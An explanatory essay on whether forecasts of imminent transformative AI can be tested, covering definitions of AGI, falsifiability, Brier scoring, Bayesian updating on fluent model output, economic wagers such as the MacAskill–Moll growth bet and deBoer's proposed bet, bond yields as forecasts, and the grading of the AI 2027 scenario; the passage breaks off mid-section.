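# Can claims of imminent transformative AI be tested, and is fluent output evidence of general capability?

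## What makes a prediction testable and an observation informative

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Company heads, researchers and forecasters have predicted that it will arrive within a few years. Such predictions became common after language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text how to continue a passage, began to write fluently. The fluent writing persuaded many people, but the reasoning from it can fail at each step. A machine that explains tax law well seems to understand it, and a machine that understands that much seems close to doing most human work. A prediction of transformative AI can be tested only if it is worded so that events could show it wrong. Fluent text can be strong evidence of wider ability or hardly any evidence at all, depending on what else could have produced it.

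### Transformative AI and AGI

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI to help the grantmaker Open Philanthropy decide which kinds of AI mattered to its giving. His short definition was AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that left a great deal to judgement, he added a longer definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. AI could be able to do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could be able to do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of world wages. Or a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself.

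Karnofsky called even this version "far from precise". The condition about jobs comes closest to being statistically testable, because it specifies a quantity, a threshold and a base year. But it concerns what AI could do, so it could be true for years while people still did the jobs. The delay between AI being able to do a kind of work and AI doing much of it is the diffusion gap.

Open Philanthropy later found that most readers took "transformative AI" to mean something much smaller than it intended, and published a chart of six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars. According to a footnote, however, the impact need not arrive by the forecast date but only be more or less "locked in" by then, as the effects of industrialisation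 may have been by 1810. This is historically reasonable, but it makes the prediction much harder to test, since in 2037 someone could look at an ordinary economy and maintain that the transformation was already certain. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raises the broader difficulty that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

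Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means the ability to match people across most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, following a standard model of human intelligence, and assigns ten points to each. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The 2023 "Levels of AGI" scheme, summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), rates systems by their capabilities and leaves out deployment, because legal and ethical obstacles can keep a capable system out of use. The researcher François Chollet instead looks at how efficiently a system picks up skill on tasks that are new to it.

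Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. The claim passed under one family, failed under three, and remained undecided under the economic family for lack of evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but it is hard to dispute that the definitions gave different results on the same evidence. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that even "human-level" is unclear until someone specifies which humans, which tasks and which tools. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) offers a taxonomy of human cognition to remedy the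 field's lack of empirical grounding.

Either AGI or transformative AI could exist without the other. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their AGI score does not directly predict automation, so a system could score 100% and still go unused. Karnofsky wanted a term that would cover AI that changed the world through the few things it did well, even if it had large gaps in its abilities.

### Why "soon" cannot fail

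Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, that a claim belongs to empirical science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it, though no number of white swans could prove it. A claim that something exists, or will exist at some unspecified time, can be proved by one sighting but can't be refuted by any finite search. "Transformative AI will come" is a claim of this second kind. Adding "soon" doesn't make it falsifiable, because "soon" sets no deadline and someone who said it in 2023 could repeat it in 2033 without contradiction.

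Forecasters make a vague claim testable through operationalisation, which means replacing it with a measurable quantity, a level that the quantity must reach and a date by which it must do so. They then write down a resolution criterion, the rule for declaring the forecast right or wrong. Two economists who bet on growth figures for a stated year, for example, have done all of this.

Sceptics can commit themselves in the same way. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made a set of dated predictions, some with dates as late as 2050. He also promised to review them in public every New Year's Day for 32 years (Brooks, 2023, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*). He has since added more predictions, which run to 2036, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*.

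In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), Brooks also described another way that claims become untestable. He imagined handing Isaac Newton an iPhone. Newton would see it glow, play music and calculate, but could not tell that it needs recharging or that it cannot turn lead into gold. Brooks thought that people arguing about a far-off technology are equally unaware of its limits, so nobody can refute any claim about it. This is a fair objection to claims that an AGI will overcome every obstacle by being clever enough. It applies less to a forecast that gives a date and specifies what the machine will still be unable to do.

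A prediction with a date and a threshold can still be hard to test. The French physicist Pierre Duhem observed in 1906 that nobody tests a hypothesis alone. Suppose a forecaster holds that AI will be able to do most office work by 2027, and infers that output per office worker will jump in 2028. The inference depends on auxiliary assumptions, namely that firms buy the systems, managers reorganise work around them, regulators permit it and national statistics register the result. If output does not jump, then the claim about AI or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the result does not show which. The forecaster can give up the claim about AI, or keep it and conclude that managers did not reorganise work.

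Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory, astronomers dropped the assumption that no further planet existed, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also proposed a new planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but never found it, and this time Newton's theory was at fault. Around 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos drew a rule from such cases. A repair is progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if it only explains the failure away. By that rule, a forecaster who blames slow adoption must make a further prediction, for instance that the few firms that did reorganise already show the jump. If those firms don't show it either, and the forecaster then blames something else, the defence is degenerating.

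### Scoring forecasts that carry a probability

Careful forecasters usually give an event a probability, such as 30%, rather than say that it will happen. Neither outcome can refute a single forecast of this kind, but a record of many forecasts can be tested. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives a 30% chance, about three in ten should happen.

The American meteorologist Glenn Brier published a way of scoring such records in 1950. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible. In the invented example below, one forecaster hedges and another gives only probabilities of 0 or 1.

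| Event | Outcome | Hedger's forecast | Squared error | Certain forecaster's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | happened | 30% | 0.49 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Second | happened | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Third | did not happen | 10% | 0.01 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Brier score | | | 0.18 | | 0.33 |

The forecaster who gave only 0% or 100% was right two times out of three but still did worse than someone who answers 50% to everything, whose score is always 0.25. This happens because the errors are squared, which also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the forecaster, and it is zero when q equals p.

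Three forecasts are far too few to tell skill from luck, and scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions. Both limits are serious for predictions of transformative AI, which would happen only once. In 2016 Karnofsky put its probability within 20 years at 10% or more. If 2036 passes without a transformation, a forecast of exactly 10% would receive a penalty of 0.01 and a sceptic's forecast of 1% would receive 0.0001, a difference that would be negligible in any longer record. If the transformation comes, the penalties would be 0.81 and 0.98. A single low-probability forecast about a distant year is therefore almost untestable in practice, however clear its wording. A series of nearer-term forecasts about related quantities provides a much stronger test.

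### Disagreement about the history of technology

Perhaps no such string would settle the matter, because the two sides differ over something other than AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues this, dividing the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will do so. In its account, they disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. It describes the answers on offer as "not liable to scientific proof".

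Their best illustration is a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the history of technology, while Modis sees S-curves, which start like exponentials and then flatten towards a ceiling. Early data can hardly distinguish the two. When an exponential has reached a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve that started along with it is only about 9% lower, a gap that noise in historical data can easily hide. So each man starts with a belief about how history goes, and the data barely change it.

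Yet several claims that Fisher and Severini discuss have been tested against evidence. Extrapolating from coal output, the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which it did not. Modis fitted an S-curve to early internet adoption and in 2005 expected use to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92% and rising, though they add that Modis had offered his number as notional. They also cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years, which bears on whether innovation is accelerating. Measurements like these can make one view of technological change more probable, though they don't prove a philosophy of history, since empirical claims are never proved.

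### What an observation is worth

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. To update on the observation, one converts the starting probability, or prior, into odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, which is why early points on a growth curve did not favor either Kurzweil or Modis.

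The calculation can be applied to a language model, here with invented figures. An observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is generally capable, meaning that it would succeed at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. The odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The system then writes a page of fluent prose. The chance of such a page is 0.99 if the system is generally capable and 0.90 if it is not, because systems without general capability also write well. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.90, or 1.1. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.275, which raises the probability from 20% to about 22%.

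Then the observer sets a task unlike anything in the system's training data, and the system succeeds. Suppose a generally capable system would succeed with probability 0.8 and any other system with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 8, so odds of 0.275 become 2.2, or a probability of about 69%. If the observer had set only this task, the probability would have been about 67%, so the fluent page added two percentage points.

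Success on the task is informative because an incapable system would pass with a probability of only 0.1. If the task had leaked into the training data and raised that probability to 0.7, the ratio would fall to about 1.1, and success would be no stronger evidence than the fluent prose. Multiplying ratios assumes that the observations are independent given the hypothesis. A system that can write one fluent page can usually write nine more, so ten fluent pages should not be counted as ten separate pieces of evidence.

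The prior matters as well, and Fisher and Severini's historical disagreements reappear as different numerical priors. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky compares several starting points. An analysis based only on how long and how hard people have tried to build AGI gives an 8% chance of it by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Someone who asks how likely any given century is to be the most important in history might start between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky thinks the second approach ignores how unusual recent centuries already are, and he put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50%.

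Evidence can close such gaps, though slowly. Suppose two observers start at 20% and 0.1% and agree on every likelihood ratio. After two independent observations with a ratio of 8, they reach 94% and 6%. After four, the more skeptical observer reaches 80%. An observation with a ratio of 1.1 would leave them almost as far apart as before.

### Performance and competence

The invented 0.90 for fluent prose looks odd at first because the corresponding figure for people is low. The distinction between competence and performance, used in psychology and linguistics, explains why. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines competence as a system's underlying knowledge (the internal rules and states that explain an ability) and performance as what the system does when prompted to show that knowledge. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction into linguistics.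 A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a performance error but still knows the grammar.

People constantly infer competence from performance, and with other people this usually works. In Brooks's example, a visitor to a foreign city gets sensible directions from a stranger and assumes that she can also explain how to pay on the bus. The assumption is sound because people learn both by living there. Fluent writing is also informative about people, because few of them learn to write fluently about a subject without learning much else about it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of people who understand tax law could write a clear page on it, and only 5% of those who don't could do so. The likelihood ratio is 16, so a clear page raises the probability that its writer understands tax law from 20% to 80%.

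A machine can achieve the same performance in a different way. Brooks wrote in 2017 that software could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" but have no chance of saying whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 full marks for commonsense, on questions such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. If Brooks was forecasting that machines would stay that narrow, he was wrong within six years. His warning against inferring general competence from performance on one task has held up better. On the Hendrycks scale, GPT-5 scored all ten points for reading and writing and none for storing new long-term memories, a combination that would be startling in a person who wrote as well.

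The distinction also guards against dismissing machines too quickly, which is Firestone's main concern. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so the dropping probably reflects poor motor control. A machine may likewise fail because of how a test presents the material or restricts the answers. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* adds that critics often score machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Working around such constraints does not always reveal a hidden ability. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech taught sign language to one, Nim Chimpsky, but he never acquired its syntax.

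In the invented example, a capable system has a 20% chance of failing the unseen task, and any other system has a 90% chance. A failure therefore lowers the observer's probability that the system is capable from 20% to about 5%. If a clumsy answer format made capable systems fail 70% of the time, the same failure would lower that probability only to 16%.

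## Wagers on what AI will do to the economy

In August 2026 five people bet a total of $300,000 on whether AI would make the US economy grow explosively by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen together staked $60,000 that it would, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it would not. Moll organized the wager, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The terms specify a quantity, a threshold and a date, which a prediction that transformative AI is coming "soon" does not.

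### The terms of the growth wager

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a wager on US real GDP per capita, which is the country's inflation-adjusted output per person. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, this figure is at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest figure for any quarter up to one year before. US output per person has long grown by about 2% a year, and at that rate a 15% rise takes seven years. MacAskill's side is therefore betting that roughly all the growth normally expected before the deadline will happen within twelve months.

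Under the wager's rule, only the part of a rise above the previous peak counts, which excludes recoveries from recessions. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and then climbed back to 100 within a year, it would have grown by 17.6%, but people would be no richer on average than before the slump. Similarly, after the pandemic lockdowns, US output in the second quarter of 2021 was about 12% higher than a year earlier but only slightly above its level at the end of 2019.

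Another clause restricts the population to human beings. Without it, if AI doubled output and statisticians added as many AI systems to the population as there are people, official output per head would not change.

The parties also had to decide which version of the figures to use, because the agency that compiles them, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), revises each quarter's number as more data come in. The bet settles as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, but if that release puts growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the agency's third estimate. Later revisions do not reopen the bet, so the loser cannot withhold payment in the hope of a better number.

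The parties use real GDP so that rising prices don't count as growth in output. They also adjust the payments by the consumer price index from August 2026 so that inflation doesn't reduce their value. If inflation were 3% a year, the $40,000 that Moll has staked against MacAskill would become about $50,000 by early 2034. Nobody has deposited any money, and each bettor relies on the others' reputations.

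None of the clauses requires that AI cause the growth. US real GDP grew by 18.9% in 1942, when the country was mobilising for war, and a similar mobilisation before 2034 could win the bet for MacAskill's side even if AI contributed nothing. Conversely, MacAskill's side would lose if the economy grew by 10% a year for seven years, even though output per person would nearly double, which most people would call a transformation.

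GDP may also be a poor measure of technological progress. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technology could in principle accelerate by many orders of magnitude while real GDP growth hardly changed. One possible reason is that statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose AI triples the output of some service in a year, and the price falls so far that people spend only 2% of their money on it. The tripling would add about four percentage points to measured growth. Haircuts and housing, on which people would still spend a great deal, would hold the total down. So a win for Moll would be good evidence against explosive GDP growth by 2033, but weaker evidence against explosive technological progress.

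### What odds of 4:1 imply

Moll's side stakes four dollars for each dollar that MacAskill's side stakes. If the probability of explosive growth is p, a dollar bet on it makes an average profit of 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1. Neither side expects to profit when p is 20%, which is the wager's implied probability. Someone who believes the probability is 30% expects to make 50 cents per dollar, or $5,000 on MacAskill's $10,000 stake. If Moll thought the probability was 5%, he would expect to make $7,500 from the same bet, because he would have a 95% chance of winning $10,000 and a 5% chance of losing $40,000.

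Both bettors can expect a profit because they disagree about the probability. The odds imply only that one puts it above 20% and the other below, and even this holds only if a dollar is worth as much to them in a boom as in an ordinary economy. It probably isn't, because an extra thousand dollars matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and explosive growth would make many people rich just when the winners collected.

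Economists often assume for simplicity that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so someone twice as rich values it half as much. Suppose a bettor would be k times as rich after explosive growth as without it. A four-dollar prize is then worth 4/k, and the bet is fair when 4p/k = 1 − p, or p = k/(k + 4).

| Bettor's income if growth explodes, compared with income if it does not | Probability at which the 4:1 bet is fair |
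|---|---|
| Half as large | 11% |
| The same | 20% |
| 1.7 times as large | 30% |
| Twice as large | 33% |
| Four times as large | 50% |
| Ten times as large | 71% |

A believer who puts the chance of explosive growth at 30%, and expects it to double his income, should therefore turn the bet down. A sceptic with the same expectations should accept it, because he would hardly miss the money if he had to pay. Such wagers therefore favour the sceptics, and a believer's refusal to bet at 4:1 does not show that he privately thinks the chance is below 20%. For people who expect AI to take their jobs, betting on explosive growth works as insurance, and it can be worth doing at a probability of little more than 11%.

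MacAskill's case differs because Moll would pay the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or on reducing existential risk. The money's value would depend on what such a charity could still achieve once growth had exploded, which could be a great deal or very little. With a growth bet, unlike a bet on human extinction, there would at least be somebody to pay.

### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

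Six months earlier, the writer Fredrik deBoer, a sceptic, had proposed a bet to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. In a passage quoted by a reader in an Astral Codex Ten discussion, deBoer offered to bet $5,000 that AI would "not meaningfully disrupt the economy in the next three years", with payment on 14 February 2029. He chose economic statistics because people can't argue about them as they do about the meaning of AGI. Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes deBoer's complaint that undefined terms "let people move the goalposts endlessly".

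DeBoer listed 17 conditions, all of which must be true on the final day for him to win. Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, opened two sets of questions about them. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* asks whether all 17 will hold, and Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* prices each condition separately. A price of 89% means that traders, taken together, put the chance at about 89%. These are ten of the conditions:

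| Condition on 14 February 2029 | Price |
|---|---|
| Unemployment is no higher than 18% | 89% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force | 87% |
| No official occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its level of February 2026 | 86% |
| Labour productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year and 20% in all | 78% |
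| The S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its earlier level | 87% |
| Combined jobs of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers are down by no more than 45% | 85% |
| The real median wage in computing and mathematical jobs is down by no more than 60% | 92% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, is below 0.60 | 92% |

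Alexander did not take the bet. TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer, reports that Alexander wanted a term of ten years instead of three and that the two never agreed on terms. DeBoer called this a motte-and-bailey, which means making an extravagant claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The report is a second-hand account from Alexander's opponent and contains at least one error. It puts unemployment at 15% during the 2008 financial crisis, but the rate peaked at 10%. However, the ten-year counter-offer fits the probabilities that Alexander later published.

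DeBoer's limits are very wide. According to TBPN, US productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade, and his ceiling for a single year is about three times the 2025 rate. He could still win the bet with unemployment at 17%, or with GDP up by 30% in three years, about 9% a year. But he loses if any one of his 17 predictions fails.

### Why seventeen safe conditions are not safe together

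If each of the 17 conditions had a 90% chance of holding, and they were independent, the chance of all of them holding would be 0.9^17, or about 17%. Multiplying the actual prices from the separate market gives only 8%. Yet traders put deBoer's chance of winning at 60% on 18 February 2026, according to Manifold, and at 61% five days later.

Correlation could explain most of this difference. Economic indicators tend to worsen together, because a depression that pushed unemployment above 18% would probably also sink share prices and household incomes. In an invented example, a three-year period has a 71% chance of being calm, in which case each condition holds with probability 99%, and a 29% chance of upheaval, in which case each holds with probability 68%. Each condition still holds 90% of the time overall, but all 17 hold together about 60% of the time, because the failures are concentrated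 in the upheaval. If the same upheaval broke every condition at once, the chance that all would hold would be 90%. The chance that all hold can never exceed the chance of the least likely condition, which is 71% at Manifold's prices.

The market figures do not prove this explanation, because the separate prices may be too low. Few traders bother to tie up play money for three years to earn a few per cent on a near-certainty. One participant thought that no condition had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, except perhaps the one about occupational categories. If that condition has a 71% chance of holding and the other 16 have a 99% chance each, the chance that all hold is again about 60%, even with no correlation between them. If deBoer lost, the cause would probably be an upheaval that broke many of his conditions under the first explanation, and one badly worded clause under the second.

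That clause requires that no Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) occupational category lose half its jobs, but it doesn't specify the size of a category. The official classification has 23 major groups, which divide into 867 detailed occupations. If each category had a 0.1% chance of halving within three years, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one would halve would be 2% for the major groups and 58% for the detailed occupations. Traders on Manifold disagreed about which deBoer meant, and one pointed to interpreters and translators, a detailed occupation that AI already threatens. Kling worried about some tiny category shrinking from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. In *zeshen's Shortform*, zeshen took deBoer's side on every condition except this one, for the same reason. DeBoer could thus lose his $5,000 because half of translators' jobs had disappeared, even if the economy otherwise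 looked much as it did in 2026.

He could also lose because of something unrelated to AI. A commenter under Kling's post, evidently deBoer himself, wrote that he set the unemployment limit at 18% because the rate had reached 15% only a few years earlier "due to an entirely non-AI reason", the pandemic, and that he found it hard to choose thresholds that such a catastrophe would not cross. Wider limits make a false alarm less likely, but they also let large effects of AI pass as normal. A limit of 10% would catch smaller effects, but it would also catch ordinary recessions.

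If deBoer lost, knowing which of the bet's conditions had failed would be more informative than knowing that he had lost. In a recession, unemployment rises while output falls. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, unemployment and productivity should rise together, as a reader at Astral Codex Ten suggested, and output should rise too. Productivity alone would be a poor guide, because it sometimes rises in recessions when firms dismiss their least productive workers first. A bet that paid out only if unemployment and output both rose sharply would be narrower than deBoer's and a much better test of claims about AI.

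Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, leaving aside the clause about categories. He also thought many or all of the benchmarks would be breached within six or eight years, so he expected deBoer to win the bet but be wrong about AI.

### Expecting AGI and normal statistics

Alexander published his own probabilities in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines the diffusion gap as the time from AGI's arrival until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of being shorter than three years and a 50% chance of being shorter than ten. All of this assumes no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause in AI research.

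He bases his estimate of the gap on the personal computer, which by his account took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halves this because AI has so far spread faster. The gap could be even shorter if AI systems installed themselves and trained the staff, and regulation could make it much longer. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s, and GDP goes "vertical" around the end of that decade or early in the next.

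Some of Alexander's readers responded to his 25% chance of AGI by 2027 by proposing bets. One at Astral Codex Ten argued that employment in knowledge work should then be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered him odds of 3:1, which are fair for an event with a 25% chance. Others pointed out that a collapse requires both AGI and fast diffusion. Alexander's figures give a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance of a gap of under three years, so the chance of both by 2030 is 1 in 16 and the fair odds would be 15:1. This calculation treats the two as independent and leaves out cases such as AGI in 2028 with a gap of under two years, so the full probability is somewhat higher. It is still far too low to justify an even bet on visible disruption by February 2029. The quoted terms of deBoer's offer state no odds, which would normally mean even money. If deBoer had a 60% chance of winning,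 Alexander could have expected to lose $1,000 by accepting.

Alexander was consistent with his stated beliefs when he refused deBoer's bet, because unemployment could stay at 4 or 5% until 2030 without requiring him to change his mind about AGI. Sceptics worry that he could keep his view indefinitely if unemployment stayed at that level.

Alexander stated the diffusion gap in advance, not after a failed prediction, and attached numbers that limit it. It is therefore hard to call the gap an escape, since a long wait would count against him. If AI could do 90% of knowledge work in 2031 but still did very little of it in 2041, an event he gave a 50% chance would not have happened. The gap's existence is hardly controversial, since he remarks that everyone agrees diffusion is hard. But he published these numbers four months after deBoer's offer, so readers cannot tell from them what he would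 have said in February, which leaves some room for suspicion.

The upper end of the forecast is weaker because Alexander gives no 75% figure for the gap, on the grounds that by then other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete. This leaves half of his probability on gaps of more than ten years, with no date by which any of them should have ended. One reader at Astral Codex Ten argued that the prediction becomes much harder to falsify if AI changes how people do their jobs without reducing the number of jobs, and that the same could have been said of WhatsApp or fibre optics. Another reader thought that the remaining 10% of knowledge work might grow until it employed as many people as all knowledge work does now, in which case employment figures would look normal even after diffusion was complete.

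Employment statistics are therefore a poor test of Alexander's claim about AGI, but researchers could test it more directly. They could give an AI system the same materials and deadlines as people in a sample of real knowledge-work jobs, and have employers judge the results without knowing who did the work. If no system could do close to 90% of the jobs in 2034, that would count against his claim, whatever the unemployment rate was. Diffusion also has early signs, such as changes in the employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations. A believer who cites the gap could use these signs to make the further predictions required by Lakatos's rule.

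### Interest rates as a forecast

Bond prices offer a way around the diffusion gap, because investors act on what they expect long before it shows up in output. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would already be high if investors expected transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. In both cases, lenders would demand a higher return.

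Standard theory expresses this as r = ρ + γg + δ, where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and δ is the annual probability of extinction. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, as in the table of betting odds above, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them. In that case, with impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3%. Growth of 15% would raise it to 16%, and an extinction risk of 5% a year with growth still at 2% would raise it to 8%.

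Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also compared past real interest rates with later economic growth, and found that higher rates tended to precede faster growth. In early 2023 the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of only about 1.5%. They concluded that investors were not expecting transformative AI, whether benign or lethal, within that time. A reader of Astral Codex Ten similarly inferred in 2026 that AI would be lucrative but not disruptive enough to affect the prices of other assets.

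Low interest rates are strong evidence against investors being confident of an imminent growth explosion, but much weaker evidence against their giving it a moderate chance. We can illustrate this with a bond that repays in ten years, using the same values for impatience and γ. In an ordinary world, consumption grows by 2% a year for all ten years. In an explosive one, it grows by 2% a year for the first five years and 15% a year for the next five.

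| Probability that investors give to explosive growth | Real yield on the ten-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.7% |
| 100% | 9.5% |

If investors shared the 20% probability implied by the growth wager, the yield would be only one percentage point higher than if they ruled out explosive growth. Government borrowing and central bank policy can easily move yields by that much. The simple formula also gives 3% for an ordinary world, twice what the US government was paying in early 2023, so it is a poor guide to how high rates should be. Comparisons across countries and over time are more informative than the level on a single day.

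Another problem is that the theory treats the population as one person who receives the average gain. Actual savers may fear that AI will take their jobs and enrich somebody else, in which case they would save more and rates would fall. Investors may also be wrong about AI. Someone who thought they were underestimating it could profit by betting against long-term bonds, whose prices fall when rates rise. But the trade might take years to pay off, and if growth did explode, the profit would come, as with MacAskill's wager, when money was worth less to the winner.

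In a 2025 study, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to avoid the problem of levels by measuring how US bond yields changed around the major AI model releases of 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they should have risen if each release had made investors expect transformative AI sooner. The fall appeared in ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds, and was concentrated at longer maturities. In a standard model, such a fall means that investors lowered their growth forecasts, gave less probability to extreme outcomes such as extinction or an economy without scarcity, or both.

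Two years contain few major releases, and inflation figures, central bank decisions and other news that moves bond yields can arrive in the same weeks. The sample also ends in 2024, before AI systems could do much work unaided. Investors see most releases coming, so yields react only to how a model differs from what they expected. Suppose investors gave explosive growth a 20% chance, and a slightly disappointing model lowered it to 18%. In the ten-year example above, the yield would fall from 4.0% to 3.9%. An economist studying that release would record a fall in yield, even though investors still thought explosive growth nearly as likely as the 4:1 odds imply.

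## AI 2027: a dated scenario and its grading

The bet on explosive growth may not be settled until 2034, but readers can check a forecast much sooner if it also dates the steps along the way. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, gives such dates for transformative AI. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own programming early in 2027 and then its own research. By the end of that year it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *AI 2027* predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had.

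Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in 2024. His co-authors on *AI 2027* include the forecaster Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander, the blogger who turned down deBoer's bet. Kokotajlo had published a similar scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander said the 2021 scenario read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the years that followed, but he was not a neutral judge because he had co-written the sequel.

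Several of the predictions in AI 2027 are numerical:

| Date in the scenario | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The leading AI company is worth $500 billion | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
| Mid-2025 | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | The best score was 74.5% |
| End of 2025 | The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | OpenAI had about $20 billion |
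| April 2026 | The leading company is worth $1 trillion | $852 billion officially, slightly over $1 trillion on secondary markets |
| End of 2026 | Annualised revenue reaches $55 billion, and AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | AI is a superhuman coder | Not yet due |
| End of 2027 | AI is superintelligent | Not yet due |

AI 2027 states its other predictions in words. It predicts that the first AI agents will be impressive but unreliable, that OpenBrain will lead its rivals by three to nine months, and that the Chinese government will consolidate the country's AI projects in mid-2026.

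### From a metric to a pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 themselves, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction they estimated a "pace of progress", where 1 means progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

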